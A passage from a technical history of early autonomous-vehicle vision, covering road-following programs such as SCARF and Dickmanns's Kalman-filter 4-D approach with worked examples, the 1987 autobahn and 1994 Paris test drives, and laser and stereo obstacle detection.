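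DeMenthon compared his zero-bank method with the vanishing-point and flat-ground methods on computer-drawn pictures of an S-shaped road, both on level ground and crossing hills and valleys of two sizes. On level ground, the flat-ground method was better than his. On the hills and in the valleys, his method recovered the road's shape much more accurately than the other two, and the vanishing-point method underestimated the first bend and then went badly wrong. But the drawings had perfect edges, and DeMenthon had not yet tried his method on pictures of real roads. It also assumed that the road did not bank, whereas real roads bank in bends, usually by about 3 percent and at most by 10. The program still had to assume flat ground to place its first sleeper.

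### Carnegie Mellon's SCARF

The Maryland and Martin Marietta programs traced the road's edges first and then worked out the road's shape from them, so a ragged edge distorted the result. At Carnegie Mellon, Jill Crisman and Charles Thorpe developed SCARF (Supervised Classification Applied to Road Following) for the Navlab vehicles. It looked instead for the road-shaped region that best matched the colours in the whole picture.

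SCARF shrank the picture to save time, then used a Bayes classifier to give each pixel a probability of being road (Crisman and Thorpe, *SCARF*, 1993). The version in *Color Vision for Road Following* (Crisman and Thorpe, 1990) combined two colour cameras, which gave six numbers per pixel instead of three. Two cameras can cover a wider range of brightness than a single camera if one is set for sunlight and the other for shade.

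The program described a possible road by two numbers, its angle and its sideways offset, rather than tracing its boundary. It compared many combinations of the two with the probabilities in the picture. This is a form of Hough search, in which each pixel counts toward every road that would contain it. The program then sent the best match to the program that planned the vehicle's path.

Scoring whole regions made the method tolerant of mistakes about individual pixels. Suppose the score is the average road probability of the pixels inside a candidate region. If shadows and dead leaves cover 30 percent of the true road and those pixels get a probability of 0.2, while the rest get 0.9, the road still scores 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. A candidate shifted onto the grass would include more low-probability pixels and score lower. A program that traced edges might have followed the outline of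 the leaves instead.

Junctions made the search much larger. Three roads described by two numbers each have six unknowns, and trying 20 values for each unknown would mean 64 million combinations. *Perception for Outdoor Navigation* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1990) describes how SCARF searched for one road at a time. It found the main road first, then the largest branch, which could leave the main road at any point and angle. It assumed that any further branch left from the same point, so only the angle was unknown. With 20 values for each unknown, this takes 400 + 400 + 20 = 820 trials. The search stopped when no remaining candidate had a probability above 0.5.

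After SCARF found the road in a picture, it used the pixels inside and outside the road to update its colour groups for the next picture. This let it follow gradual changes in the surface, but a program that adapts this way can also learn the wrong colours if it mistakes grass for road.

The researchers developed SCARF mainly on a bicycle path in Pittsburgh, then tried it on gravel roads, dirt roads and unmarked suburban streets. Thorpe and Kanade report that it worked very well on gravel and dirt. The hardest case was a dirt road through a forest, which differed from the forest floor mainly in having fewer leaves. SCARF could follow this road even though it had no clear border.

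SCARF could handle sun and shadow in the same picture, but it relied on the light staying constant from one picture to the next. If a cloud covered the sun, the colours SCARF had just learned no longer matched the scene. *UNSCARF, A Color Vision System for the Detection of Unstructured Roads* (1991) describes a slower program that Crisman and Thorpe wrote for such conditions. UNSCARF started afresh with each picture. It grouped nearby pixels of similar colour, without first deciding which colours meant road, and then looked for the set of groups with the most road-like shape. It also needed no prediction of where the road would be, so it could find the road at the start of a drive.

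### What went wrong outdoors

Failures in the field mostly occurred because the colour of the light reaching the camera differed from the colour of the road. Turk and colleagues report that the Autonomous Land Vehicle had the most difficulty with dirt on the road, glare from a low sun, shadows and tarmac patches.

Dirt that vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac was the same colour as the verge, so the program could exclude part of a drivable road. If the dirt covered the sampling area, the threshold could rise until the verge counted as road too. The new tarmac in repair patches scored lower than the old surface, so a threshold based mainly on a patch could exclude the rest of the road. The engineers enlarged the sampling area to reduce this risk.

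Low sun was a problem because a shiny surface reflects the colour of the light as well as its own. Lowrie and colleagues had already tried blurring the picture to hide exposed stones in the road surface. Blurring can smooth out the contrast between stones, but it cannot restore the colour of a whole stretch of road that is reflecting the sun.

Tree shadows divided the road into light and dark regions, so a single threshold could fail, as in the example above. Programs that looked for edges instead of colours could also mistake a tree trunk for a road, because a trunk has two long, nearly parallel sides, much like a road seen from a vehicle.

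Each remedy suited only some of these conditions. Using blue's share of the light helped in strong sun, constant-width models helped on hills if the segmentation was accurate, and UNSCARF handled changing light but took longer. Thorpe and Kanade concluded that any single segmentation method would fail in some circumstances. They also noted that most existing systems had no measure of how confident they should be, and that many would follow a wrong result until the vehicle had left the road.

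Their group developed YARF (Yet Another Road Follower) for marked roads, using a separate method to detect each feature. On a typical rural road, it found the centre line by looking for yellow pixels and the white line at the side by looking for a bright bar of the right width and direction. When a search failed, the program tried to identify the cause, since a missing line might mean that the markings had changed or that a junction was coming up. In about a year, the group raised YARF's top speed from 1 to 15 km/h, but people still had to choose the features and write a detector for each one.

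The engineers also had to adjust their programs to the conditions of the day. Before a test run, the Martin Marietta team measured the camera's tilt and focal length. They often chose the colour weights by hand at the start and kept them for the whole run. The best weights changed with the weather and the season, so the team wanted the program to calculate them. A different road could also require different settings. The National Academies reported that road following at the end of the 1980s was still limited to dry daylight, gentle changes of curvature and well-defined edges, and that engineers were reaching the limit of how much they could retune by hand each time the visibility or the vegetation changed.

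## Following the road by prediction

The model-based program from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich started with an estimate of the road's shape and the vehicle's motion. It predicted where the road's edges should appear in the next picture, then corrected the estimate using the difference between the predicted and observed positions. Most of the American programs instead started with a picture and worked backwards to the shape of the road. Dickmanns called his method the 4-D approach because the program described the scene in three dimensions of space and one of time.

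Dickmanns was a control engineer from aerospace research. Since the early 1960s, engineers in his field had used the Kalman filter to estimate the path of a moving object from unreliable measurements. The filter predicts how the object will move, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to more reliable ones. Dickmanns treated the camera as another source of unreliable measurements for the filter.

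His group first tried this in the early 1980s on a cart that moved back and forth to keep a rod upright. Dickmanns and Graefe (1988), in *Dynamic Monocular Machine Vision*, explain that the program needed the positions of only two points on the rod and could ignore the floor and the background. The program predicted where the rod would be, so it had to search less than 1 percent of each picture.

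For road driving, Dickmanns wanted a setting that was visually simple but useful in practice. He recounts in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that he chose the autobahn because it had no pedestrians, crossroads or traffic lights, and because engineers had built it to known rules. High speed didn't worry him because, at 108 km/h and ten pictures per second, a van moves 3 metres between pictures, so a piece of road first seen 30 metres ahead appears in about eight pictures before it is 5 metres away.

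### A road described by two numbers

Curvature measures how much a road changes direction per metre, and equals 1 divided by the radius of the bend. A bend with a radius of 500 metres has a curvature of 1 ÷ 500 = 0.002 per metre. German engineers join straight sections to bends with curves called clothoids, whose curvature changes steadily with distance. A driver at constant speed can follow one by turning the steering wheel at a steady rate. The program used the same rule:

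c = c0 + c1 × l

Here c is the curvature at a distance l ahead of the van, c0 is the curvature at the van, and c1 is the change in curvature per metre. Over l metres, the road turns by c0 × l + c1 × l² ÷ 2. Adding up the sideways movement that results gives a formula that is accurate for gentle bends over short distances:

sideways offset = c0 × l² ÷ 2 + c1 × l³ ÷ 6

On a bend with a constant radius of 500 metres, c1 is zero, and the lane has shifted by 0.002 × 30² ÷ 2 = 0.9 metres at 30 metres ahead. At 10 metres the shift is only 0.1 metres, so the program has to look well ahead to measure a bend. If the curvature also increases by 0.00002 per metre, which would take a road from straight to a 500-metre radius in 100 metres, the second term adds 0.09 metres to the shift at 30 metres.

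This description leaves out where the road is on a map and which way it points, because a program doesn't need either to stay in its lane. *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, on the group's website, gives this omission and the filter as the two keys to the method's success. The description also makes changes in the road easy to predict. After the van has driven s metres, the curvature at its new position should be c0 + c1 × s.

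Bends had caused errors in Schmidt's simulations at Stanford, and the Munich group at first had a constant error on bends. Dickmanns and Zapp (1987), in *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*, report that they removed this constant error by calculating the road's curvature from the pictures.

### The predict and correct equations

Besides c0 and c1, the program has to estimate how the van is moving. A simplified version needs two more quantities: the van's sideways position in the lane, and the angle between the van and the lane. If the van's own path has a curvature k, set by the steering, then after s metres:

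new position = position + angle × s

new angle = angle + (k − c0) × s

new c0 = c0 + c1 × s

new c1 = c1

The Kalman filter handles all four quantities together, as a list called the state. It also keeps track of how uncertain they are. The prediction takes three steps:

x\* = A x + B u

P\* = A P Aᵀ + Q

z\* = f(x\*)

The program then finds the edges in the new picture and makes the correction:

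K = P\* Jᵀ (J P\* Jᵀ + R)⁻¹

new x = x\* + K (z − z\*)

new P = P\* − K J P\*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The current best estimate of the state |
| u | The steering command |
| A | How the present state affects the next one, as in the four equations above |
| B | How steering affects the next state |
| P | The uncertainty of the estimate |
| Q | The uncertainty added in each cycle, for example by bumps and wind |
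| z | The measured positions of the edges in the picture |
| f | The rules of perspective, which convert a state into positions in the picture |
| J | How far each edge would move in the picture for a small change in each part of the state |
| R | The uncertainty of the measurements |
| K | The gain, which sets how much each error changes each part of the estimate |
| \* | A predicted value, before the correction |
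| ᵀ and ⁻¹ | The transpose and inverse of a matrix (a table of numbers) |

The function f calculates the picture from the road and the viewing position, which is easier than calculating the road from the picture. A given road seen from a given position produces only one picture, but many different roads could produce the same picture. The programs in Maryland and Denver therefore needed to assume flat ground or constant width to work backwards. The Munich program never had to do that calculation directly, though its model of the road and the van had assumptions built in.

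### One cycle in numbers

Suppose the van enters a right-hand bend at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the program completes ten cycles per second. The last estimate was c0 = 0.00196 and c1 = 0.00002. The van covers 2 metres in a cycle, so the predicted curvature is 0.00196 + 0.00002 × 2 = 0.002, which corresponds to a radius of 500 metres.

Thirty metres ahead, the lane should have shifted to the right by 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 metres. If the van is centred in a 3.6-metre-wide lane and parallel to it, the right-hand marking starts 1.8 metres to the right of the van's centre and should be 1.8 + 0.99 = 2.79 metres to the right at that distance. For a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, the marking should appear 500 × 2.79 ÷ 30 = 46.5 pixels to the right of the picture's centre.

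The program searches around that point and finds the marking at 48.5 pixels, an error of 2 pixels. To keep the example short, assume that only c0 is uncertain, so that every symbol stands for a single number. Raising c0 by 0.001 would move the marking by 0.45 metres at that distance, or 7.5 pixels, so J is 7,500. Suppose the predicted curvature has a typical error of 0.0002, which corresponds to 1.5 pixels, and the measurement also has a typical error of 1.5 pixels. P\* and R are the squares of these errors:

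K = 0.0002² × 7,500 ÷ (7,500² × 0.0002² + 1.5²) = 0.0000667

The correction is 2 × 0.0000667 = 0.00013, which raises the curvature to 0.00213 and reduces the estimated radius to about 469 metres. Because the prediction and the measurement were equally reliable, the program moved its estimate halfway to the curvature that would fully explain the error. If a poorer picture had raised the typical measurement error to 3 pixels, the program would have moved the estimate only a fifth of the way, to a radius of about 487 metres.

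In practice, the error could also occur because the van is farther to the left than the program had estimated, or is pointing more to the left. With the same camera, each of these could move the marking by 2 pixels at 30 metres, but their effects differ closer to the van.

| Possible cause | Shift at 10 metres | Shift at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Van 12 cm farther left | 6 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Van pointing 0.23 degrees farther left | 2 pixels | 2 pixels |
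| Curvature higher by 0.00027 | 0.7 pixels | 2 pixels |

J contains these patterns, so the filter can use errors at several distances to calculate how much to change each part of the estimate. Dickmanns (1993) points out in *The 4-D Approach to Visual Control of Autonomous Systems* that even one measurement can update the whole state, since the model supplies the missing information. But if the program has too few measurements for too long, some parts of the estimate drift.

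### Why small processors were enough

The program needed only the latest picture because its estimate, which included the van's speed and direction, already contained the information from earlier ones. Other programs measured movement by comparing successive pictures, which required storing earlier pictures and magnified errors. For example, if each picture gives the van's position to within 5 centimetres and the pictures are 0.08 seconds apart, the typical error in the calculated speed is √2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.08, or about 0.9 metres per second. The filter avoids this by building up its speed estimate over many cycles.

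Ignoring most of the picture saved more computation. In the worked example, the typical difference between prediction and measurement is about 2 pixels, so a search of 6 pixels on either side of the predicted position would nearly always include the marking. Dickmanns and Graefe describe a search for the left side of a road that covered 2,016 pixels, or 3 percent of the picture. The program moved a small pattern of plus and minus signs along five parallel lines crossing the predicted edge. At each position, it added the brightness of the pixels under the plus signs and subtracted that of the pixels under the minus signs. The total was highest where a bright area met a dark one in the expected direction.

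The pattern had only 14 active points, and the computer could apply it without multiplying, an operation that was slow on the processors of the time. Applying it at all 2,016 pixels would have taken only about 28,000 additions and subtractions. The whole search took less than 33 milliseconds on an Intel 8086, a processor then common in personal computers. By contrast, Dickmanns and Graefe cite an estimate that dividing a picture into regions takes about 1,000 operations per pixel, or 100 million for a picture of 100,000 pixels.

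Processing pictures quickly also made the task easier. When pictures are close together in time, most edges move only one or two pixels between them, so the program can look for each edge in a small area. A slower program has to search a larger area, which slows it further. Dickmanns therefore insisted on about ten pictures per second from the start, while most other groups spent seconds or minutes on each picture and expected faster computers to make their programs fast enough.

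The group's computer, the BVV 2, had about a dozen Intel processors. Each one that analysed the picture searched for its own edges in its own window and didn't need to coordinate with the others. These processors passed the edge positions to a higher level, which updated the estimate and sent back the next search locations. A complete cycle took 80 milliseconds. Road following and the other tasks the group had tried by 1988 never needed more than about ten features at a time.

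Individual searches often went wrong. In one example, the white line was faint where the third of the five search lines crossed it, and the program found the edge of the tarmac instead. A more careful search could have avoided the mistake but would have taken longer. Dickmanns and Graefe preferred the faster search because the higher level could discard a point that was far from the others, and the missing line usually reappeared within a few pictures.

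If the program lost an edge completely, for instance when the van drove under a bridge before the camera had adjusted to the dark, it could continue briefly on predictions alone. At 96 km/h, the van would cover about 13 metres in half a second without measurements.

### The 1987 autobahn run

The group tested its programs in a simulator before it had a vehicle. A camera filmed a computer-drawn road on a curved screen, and the picture changed as the program steered. In 1984 the university bought a five-tonne Mercedes van, which the group named VaMoRs, and fitted it with a generator, a rack of computers, and motors for the steering, accelerator and brakes.

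In December 1986 the group demonstrated the van to Daimler-Benz on a test area in Stuttgart. VaMoRs accelerated along a painted line to 36 km/h, then followed the border between two road surfaces around a circle. The program also used the estimated curvature to choose a speed. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so the van slowed to about 25 km/h to keep it at 1 metre per second squared. According to *A.3.2 Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, on the group's website, the painted line met the circle at a slight angle by mistake. The engineers left it that way to test the vision system, and the van went on to circle the area.

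The following year, the head of the regional autobahn authority offered the group a new stretch of motorway near Dingolfing in Bavaria. It was more than 20 kilometres long and had not opened because a bridge was unfinished. The surface was complete, but some lane markings were missing. Through the spring and summer of 1987, Dickmanns's colleague Alfred Zapp and others raised the speed step by step. In August the van reached 96 km/h, the fastest its engine could take it on level road.

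Dickmanns and Graefe report that VaMoRs drove the whole stretch several times in both directions without the safety driver intervening. The group tested it in bright sunshine and light rain, and on surfaces with and without markings. It also changed lanes and joined the motorway from an entry lane, but there was no other traffic.

Dickmanns considered this about ten times better than any other vehicle guided by machine vision at the time. The Munich van was about five times faster than the American Autonomous Land Vehicle, which had a top speed of 20 km/h, but the van drove on a smooth new motorway, while the American vehicle had to deal with tracked-in dirt and patched tarmac. The evidence on reliability is also thin, since a 20-kilometre run at full speed takes less than 13 minutes. But the run showed that a camera and small on-board computers could steer a heavy van at motorway speed,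 which many engineers had doubted.

Daimler-Benz had proposed that the European programme PROMETHEUS steer cars along buried cables, much as RCA had done in the 1950s. Dickmanns argued that cables would tie cars to a fixed path like trains, while cameras could also detect obstacles and use the signs and markings already provided for human drivers. According to *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002), the 1987 run led the programme to adopt computer vision instead of cables.

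### How much the autobahn helped

The National Research Council credited the speed partly to the road. It described the system as highly tuned, with simple edge detectors that took advantage of the autobahn's regularity. Shadows, puddles, dirt and road damage could confuse the system, and it did not detect obstacles.

Prediction gave the program some protection from shadows, because a shadow outside the windows had no effect. But if a shadow ran close beside a marking, the program could mistake the shadow's edge for the marking, shift its estimate of the road, and centre the next window nearer to the shadow. Dickmanns and Graefe expected most such errors to disappear within a few pictures, but errors caused by a long shadow or a row of puddles might last longer.

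Searching only the predicted parts of an image can also miss unexpected objects. The 1987 program's predictions gave it no basis for placing a window over a box in the middle of the lane. Dickmanns and Graefe acknowledged that objects that appeared suddenly were often difficult to find, especially when it wasn't known in advance what they would look like or where they would enter the picture. Starting up was a similar problem because there was no earlier estimate to predict from, so the program assumed that the van was standing on a road and nearly parallel to it.

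Dickmanns and Zapp acknowledged that their method depended on good roads, describing it as "tailored to a well structured highway environment with good lanemarkings." Dickmanns defended the autobahn as a sensible place to start because it was simple enough for the computers of the 1980s and people actually drove there. He and Graefe planned to begin with empty motorways and add obstacles, other vehicles and junctions as they gained experience.

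The group made some progress on this plan. Its paper in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* reports that one personal computer and a set of 8086 processors were enough for the empty autobahn, and that more powerful processors installed after 1987 made road recognition much more robust under tree shadows. By 1988 the system could stop a vehicle for a stationary object, so the National Research Council's remark about obstacles applies to the autobahn run but not to the later system. Cars using the approach drove in motorway traffic near Paris in 1994 and from Munich to Denmark in 1995.

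Dickmanns accepted part of the criticism. In 2002 he wrote that most systems up to the early 1990s had used black-and-white cameras and fairly simple edge detection. He wrote that systems would probably need colour and texture to handle complex scenes in difficult light and weather. He estimated that this would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, which he did not expect before about 2010.

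### What other engineers adopted

In *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, Dickmanns (2024) notes with some disappointment that few other groups built on the method, even though he had published it regularly since 1987. His earlier papers were more positive. In 1993 he wrote that the approach was spreading worldwide and that vision researchers had widely accepted modified Kalman filters. In 2002 he wrote that combining edge detection with a filter and a curvature model appeared to be the standard way to recognise lanes.

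The accounts are compatible if they refer to different parts of the method. Other engineers adopted the filter and the curvature model for following lanes. A later driver-assistance project at the Technical University of Munich, which included Klinker, still used clothoids to describe both the detected lane lines and the road map. But other engineers mostly did not adopt Dickmanns's larger plan, in which a vehicle would interpret everything around it by predicting how objects move in space and time.

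Dickmanns gives several reasons for this. Few computer-vision researchers knew the mathematics in the 1980s, which can explain a slow start, but by his own account they were familiar with Kalman filters by 1993. Cost and reliability also mattered. He wrote in 2002 that carmakers had concentrated on assisting drivers while questions of liability remained unresolved. He added that they had chosen radar for their first distance-keeping systems because cameras were not yet reliable enough in varied light and weather.

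Dickmanns's main explanation for the years after 2000 is that other technology made this kind of vision less necessary. In 2004 and 2005, DARPA held its Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. The organisers gave each team a route as a dense series of satellite-navigation points, so the vehicles no longer had to find the road with cameras. Laser scanners could detect obstacles, and one vehicle in the 2005 race had no video cameras. Google then recruited from the winning team, and Dickmanns says Google's combination of detailed maps, satellite navigation and a rotating laser scanner became the standard approach.

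He calls this "confirmation-type" vision, because the car mostly checks its surroundings against an existing map. He contrasts it with "scout-type" vision, in which a vehicle finds its own way along an unfamiliar road. Companies might reasonably have chosen confirmation-type vision, because a car that serves a limited area can use the same map many times, and a laser scanner measures distance directly instead of estimating it from a model.

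Neural networks later became another competitor. Dickmanns wrote in 2002 that they seemed to have disappeared from road recognition, but in 2024 he acknowledged that faster processors had brought them back. He objects that many of these networks process several pictures at once, which increases the amount of data and delays the response, while his method needs only the latest picture. But faster processors also make this advantage less important than it was in 1987. Dickmanns leaves open which approach will be best and suggests that researchers try combining the two.

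## Detecting obstacles and other vehicles

A program that follows the road well can still steer a car into an obstacle. The engineers who built the Autonomous Land Vehicle added a laser scanner to detect obstacles because it measured distances directly. Dickmanns's group in Munich used only cameras and concentrated on detecting other vehicles.

### Measuring height with a laser

The Environmental Research Institute of Michigan supplied the scanner, which used two mirrors to sweep a laser beam over an area 80 degrees wide and 30 degrees high and recorded distances at 16,384 points (256 × 64). The National Research Council gives the scanner's range as 20 metres, its resolution as 3 inches (about 8 centimetres) and its rate as two images per second. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) reports that the vehicle needed 1 to 2 seconds to acquire and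 store each image.

The scanner varied the laser's brightness in a regular cycle and measured how far the returning light lagged behind the outgoing light. The lag gave the distance, but it repeated every 64 feet, so an object 70 feet away gave the same reading as one 6 feet away. *3-D Vision Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hebert, Kanade and Kweon, 1988) describes another source of error. The beam spread by about half a degree, so at 20 metres it covered a patch about 17 centimetres across. If the patch fell partly on a rock and partly on the ground behind it, the scanner returned a mixture of the two distances that matched neither.

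Even so, laser images were much easier to interpret than camera images. The scanner supplied its own light, so the sun cast no shadows in its images. *Robot motion in unstructured environment* also describes steering a land vehicle as "basically a geometric issue", and a laser image already contains the geometry.

To find an obstacle, the program assumed that the ground was a plane and calculated how far above it each point lay. For a beam pointing straight ahead,

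height above ground = scanner height − measured distance × sin(angle below the horizon)

If the scanner is 2.5 metres up, a beam 10 degrees below the horizon should reach flat ground after 14.4 metres. A reading of 12 metres means the beam has hit something 2.5 − 12 × 0.174, or about 0.4 metres, above the ground. The program grouped neighbouring points above a threshold height and reported each group as an obstacle. It could do this quickly by comparing each new image with stored images of ideal ground.

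Turk and colleagues report that in October 1986 the vehicle steered around obstacles while staying on the road. It did so slowly, partly because the scanner's range was short. If the vehicle takes 2 seconds to acquire and process an image, then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 20 km/h (11 before braking and 5 while braking), which is within the scanner's range. From 30 km/h it needs about 28 metres.

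Turk and Marra wanted to use the camera for early warning of obstacles. Their program took two pictures about a third of a second apart and subtracted one from the other. Distant road surface looks much the same in both and nearly cancels out, while an obstacle moves down a few rows and leaves a strong difference. If enough pixels differed within the road region, the vehicle would slow down until the scanner could measure the obstacle. The engineers were still testing this method in 1986, and patches of dirt and new tarmac also caused false detections.

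The vehicle at first lacked the computing power to use both sensors together. Leighty and Lane report that it couldn't analyse camera and laser images at the same time, so the program had to choose between them. *Obstacle avoidance perception processing for the autonomous land vehicle* (Dunlay, 1988) describes a later system that combined the two using a parallel computer called Warp.

### A slope mistaken for an obstacle

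The height test worked well on fairly flat roads, but in open country the ground often departed from the assumed plane. Suppose the threshold is 50 centimetres and the ground is level for 5 metres, then climbs at 5 degrees. The slope rises 8.7 centimetres per metre, so it passes the threshold 5.7 metres farther on. The program then reports everything more than 10.7 metres away as an obstacle, although any car could climb the slope.

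Ground that slopes downward causes the opposite error. If it drops at 5 degrees from the same point, the top of a 60-centimetre rock 12 metres away is level with the assumed plane, so the program misses the rock.

The stored images covered ground at several slopes, which would help on a constant slope but not where the slope changes partway through the image. Hebert and colleagues criticised the method for its "very strong assumptions" about the terrain and noted that it would miss a steep ridge if it was too low.

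Hughes Research Laboratories' software for the vehicle's off-road tests looked for steepness instead, checking for sudden jumps in distance between neighbouring points and for slopes too steep for the vehicle. At Carnegie Mellon, Hebert and colleagues divided the ground into 20-centimetre cells and fitted a small surface to the points in each one. Their program marked cells whose surface was strongly tilted or curved, and could roughly sort obstacles into holes and bumps. Its only assumption was that the ground was roughly horizontal, but averaging within cells could smooth away a real obstacle.

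The cell method was also slow. A version for ten processors took just under 2 seconds per image, which let the Navlab drive at 1 metre per second and scan the ground every 4 metres.

Talukder (2002) describes a later rule that counted something as an obstacle only if it was both steep and tall. This rule treated the 5-degree hill as passable because it isn't steep, and a low kerb because it isn't tall.

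### What counts as an obstacle off the road

In August 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle made its first cross-country drive guided by sensor data. Its software used a digital map to plan a preferred route (Olin and Tseng, 1991, *Autonomous cross-country navigation*), and a fast-reacting planner steered around obstacles. *Autonomous cross-country navigation with the ALV* (Daily, Harris and colleagues, 1988) reports experiments with known and unknown obstacles.

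The trials continued for about a year on land with ravines, scrub oak, rocks and some slopes steeper than 15 degrees, and the engineers had to reconsider what counted as an obstacle as a result.

A dense bush and a boulder returned similar clouds of raised points, but the vehicle could push through the bush. Shape alone could not reliably distinguish them, so the program needed information about what the object was made of.

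A ditch posed the opposite problem because it returned no raised points. If a scanner is mounted 2.5 metres up and a ditch 1 metre wide starts 10 metres ahead, the lowest beam to clear the near edge hits the far wall 25 centimetres below the rim. The scanner can't detect anything lower, so a shallow rut and a deep ravine produce nearly the same image. A program can look for the jump in distance between the two edges, but it can't measure the depth until the vehicle is closer.

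Whether a slope was dangerous depended on how the vehicle drove over it. When a vehicle crosses a 15-degree slope, gravity pulls it sideways with a force equivalent to an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. Turning uphill with a 10-metre radius adds 0.2 to this at 5 km/h and 3.1 at 20 km/h. The faster turn more than doubles the sideways load, so a slope that is safe at low speed may tip the vehicle over at a higher one. The National Research Council describes the resulting change as a move from detecting obstacles to judging "traversability", meaning whether a particular vehicle could cross a piece of ground at a given speed along a given path.

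The smallest obstacles the vehicle reliably detected in these trials were 2 to 3 feet (60 to 90 centimetres) high. It completed about 75 percent of its traverses, at 3.5 to 5 km/h. A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h.

The completion rate would probably have been lower on unfamiliar ground, because the engineers had chosen routes without obstacles too small to detect. The vehicle had 18 inches (46 centimetres) of ground clearance, so its underside could have hit a 50-centimetre rock that the laser could not reliably detect.

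### Distance from two cameras

Stereo vision could supply the same kind of distance map without a laser, but it needed far more computing. In 1987 a system from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre in California, became the first to drive across outdoor terrain using a distance map made from stereo pictures. It needed about 25 minutes of computing per metre, which made it slower than the Stanford Cart.

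By 1990 JPL had a method that used two pictures to map distances at 64 × 60 points every 2 seconds. For each pixel in one picture, the program compared the small area around it with areas in the other and chose the best match. Most researchers had considered this too slow and unreliable for a moving vehicle. They matched edges instead, which gave distances at only a few places and worked poorly on open ground.

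Using small pictures made the method much faster. Shrinking a picture from 512 × 480 pixels to 64 × 60 leaves one pixel for every 64 and cuts the number of positions to compare for each pixel by a factor of 8, so the total work falls by a factor of about 500. However, small obstacles disappear. The National Research Council says an obstacle must cover 5 to 10 rows of pixels. If 60 rows cover 30 degrees, five rows cover about 44 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres.

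In 1992 an army vehicle used JPL's system to detect obstacles and stop at speeds of up to 16 km/h. It did not steer around them. A later army programme, Demo II, added steering and increased the resolution. Its results show how the size of an obstacle limited the speed:

| Height of obstacle | Detection distance | Corresponding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 6 m | 5 km/h |
| 40 cm | 10 m | 13 km/h |
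| 1.5 m | 40 m | 32 km/h |

The tallest obstacles were foam rocks, and the tests with them included no smaller obstacles.

Bushes remained a problem because the program still judged obstacles by shape. *Obstacle detection for unmanned ground vehicles* (Matthies, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a method that used red and near-infrared light to separate vegetation from everything else at five to ten pictures per second. The method could tell a bush from a boulder but not from a tree, and it was not tested on a moving vehicle in Demo II.

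### Tracking traffic with cameras

A sensor with a range of 20 metres is little use on a motorway, where a car at 130 km/h covers that distance in about half a second. Cameras can record objects much farther away, but a program has to pick them out by their appearance. The laser method detected anything tall enough, while Dickmanns's program looked for patterns typical of vehicles. Dickmanns found the dark area underneath a vehicle to be the most distinctive pattern.

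The program first had to find vehicles whose positions it could not predict. The 1995–96 version searched 26 vertical strips that together covered about a third of the picture. It found up to 180 edges, grouped them into at most 20 outlines, and selected up to five objects. It checked each new object over several pictures before passing it to the programs that controlled the car, so a chance pattern in one picture was unlikely to make the car brake.

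After accepting an object, the program estimated its shape, position and motion with the same cycle of prediction and correction it used for the road.

A single camera gives only a rough estimate of distance. If a pixel covers 5 centimetres at 100 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide is 36 pixels wide at that distance and 40 pixels wide at 90 metres. An error of one pixel therefore changes the calculated distance by about 3 metres. Tracking the car through many pictures reduces the error.

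The group's partner Daimler-Benz demonstrated convoy driving in 1991 at a Fiat test site near Turin. Its van, VITA, used the Munich software to follow a car at up to 60 km/h without radar or laser. The van kept a distance that depended on its speed and stopped when the car stopped. Dickmanns credits this and other groups' demonstrations, some of which used radar or laser, with persuading sceptical senior managers in the car industry to accept automated driving by machine vision as an official goal of PROMETHEUS.

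### The 1994 demonstrations near Paris

For the programme's final demonstration, the partners equipped two second-hand Mercedes saloons, VaMP for the university and VITA-2 for Daimler-Benz. Each car had one pair of cameras facing forward and another facing back. The cameras in each pair had different focal lengths, and each pair could turn from side to side. About 60 transputers, small processors designed to work in networks, analysed the pictures and updated the lane estimate 12.5 times per second. VITA-2 also had cameras on its sides, but the Munich software for judging traffic did not use them.

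In September and October 1994, the cars carried guests in ordinary traffic on a three-lane motorway near Charles de Gaulle airport. They reached 130 km/h, the French speed limit, and drove well over 1,000 kilometres in total under computer control. They kept their lane, followed other vehicles at a distance that depended on speed, and changed lanes to overtake.

According to Dickmanns's later review, the system tracked up to five other vehicles. The 1994 paper on VaMP by Dickmanns and others puts the number at four or five vehicles in front and the same number behind, depending on the available computing power, at distances of up to about 100 metres.

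That range was adequate for moving traffic but short for a stationary obstacle. Even with firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 109 metres to stop. The range behind the car mattered for lane changes. A car approaching 40 km/h faster closes a gap of 100 metres in 9 seconds, but one approaching 110 km/h faster, as can happen on a German autobahn, closes it in just over 3 seconds.

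A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout and had to approve every lane change. When the program found the next lane free, it prompted the driver, and the car steered into the lane only after the driver had checked the traffic and switched on the indicator. The demonstrations therefore showed that the car could propose and carry out a lane change, but they did not test whether its own check of the traffic was safe enough. Dickmanns's account of the drives gives no count of how often the safety driver had to take over.

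In one recorded manoeuvre, VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane when the driver approved a move to the left. As VaMP accelerated into the middle lane, the bus moved left too, so VaMP eased off the accelerator and followed it there. VaMP then detected that the third lane was free, requested approval again, and overtook after the driver agreed. Once the bus was far enough behind, VaMP returned to the right by the same procedure.

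Dickmanns cautioned that such manoeuvres were possible only in favourable light and surroundings. His group was working on recognising moving people, but its computers were too slow to do this while driving. Looking for the dark area under a car would not help detect a box lying flat on the road. Dickmanns (2002) described the stationary obstacles that his group detected with a single camera as "relatively large".

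## Choosing a manoeuvre by written rules

By 1994 the Munich cars could find a gap in the next lane, but a person still had to approve each lane change. Other researchers worked on the tactical level of driving, writing programs that chose when to follow, overtake, wait or leave the motorway. Nearly all of these programs drove simulated cars, and the simulator supplied the positions of the other vehicles.

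### An expert system for the motorway

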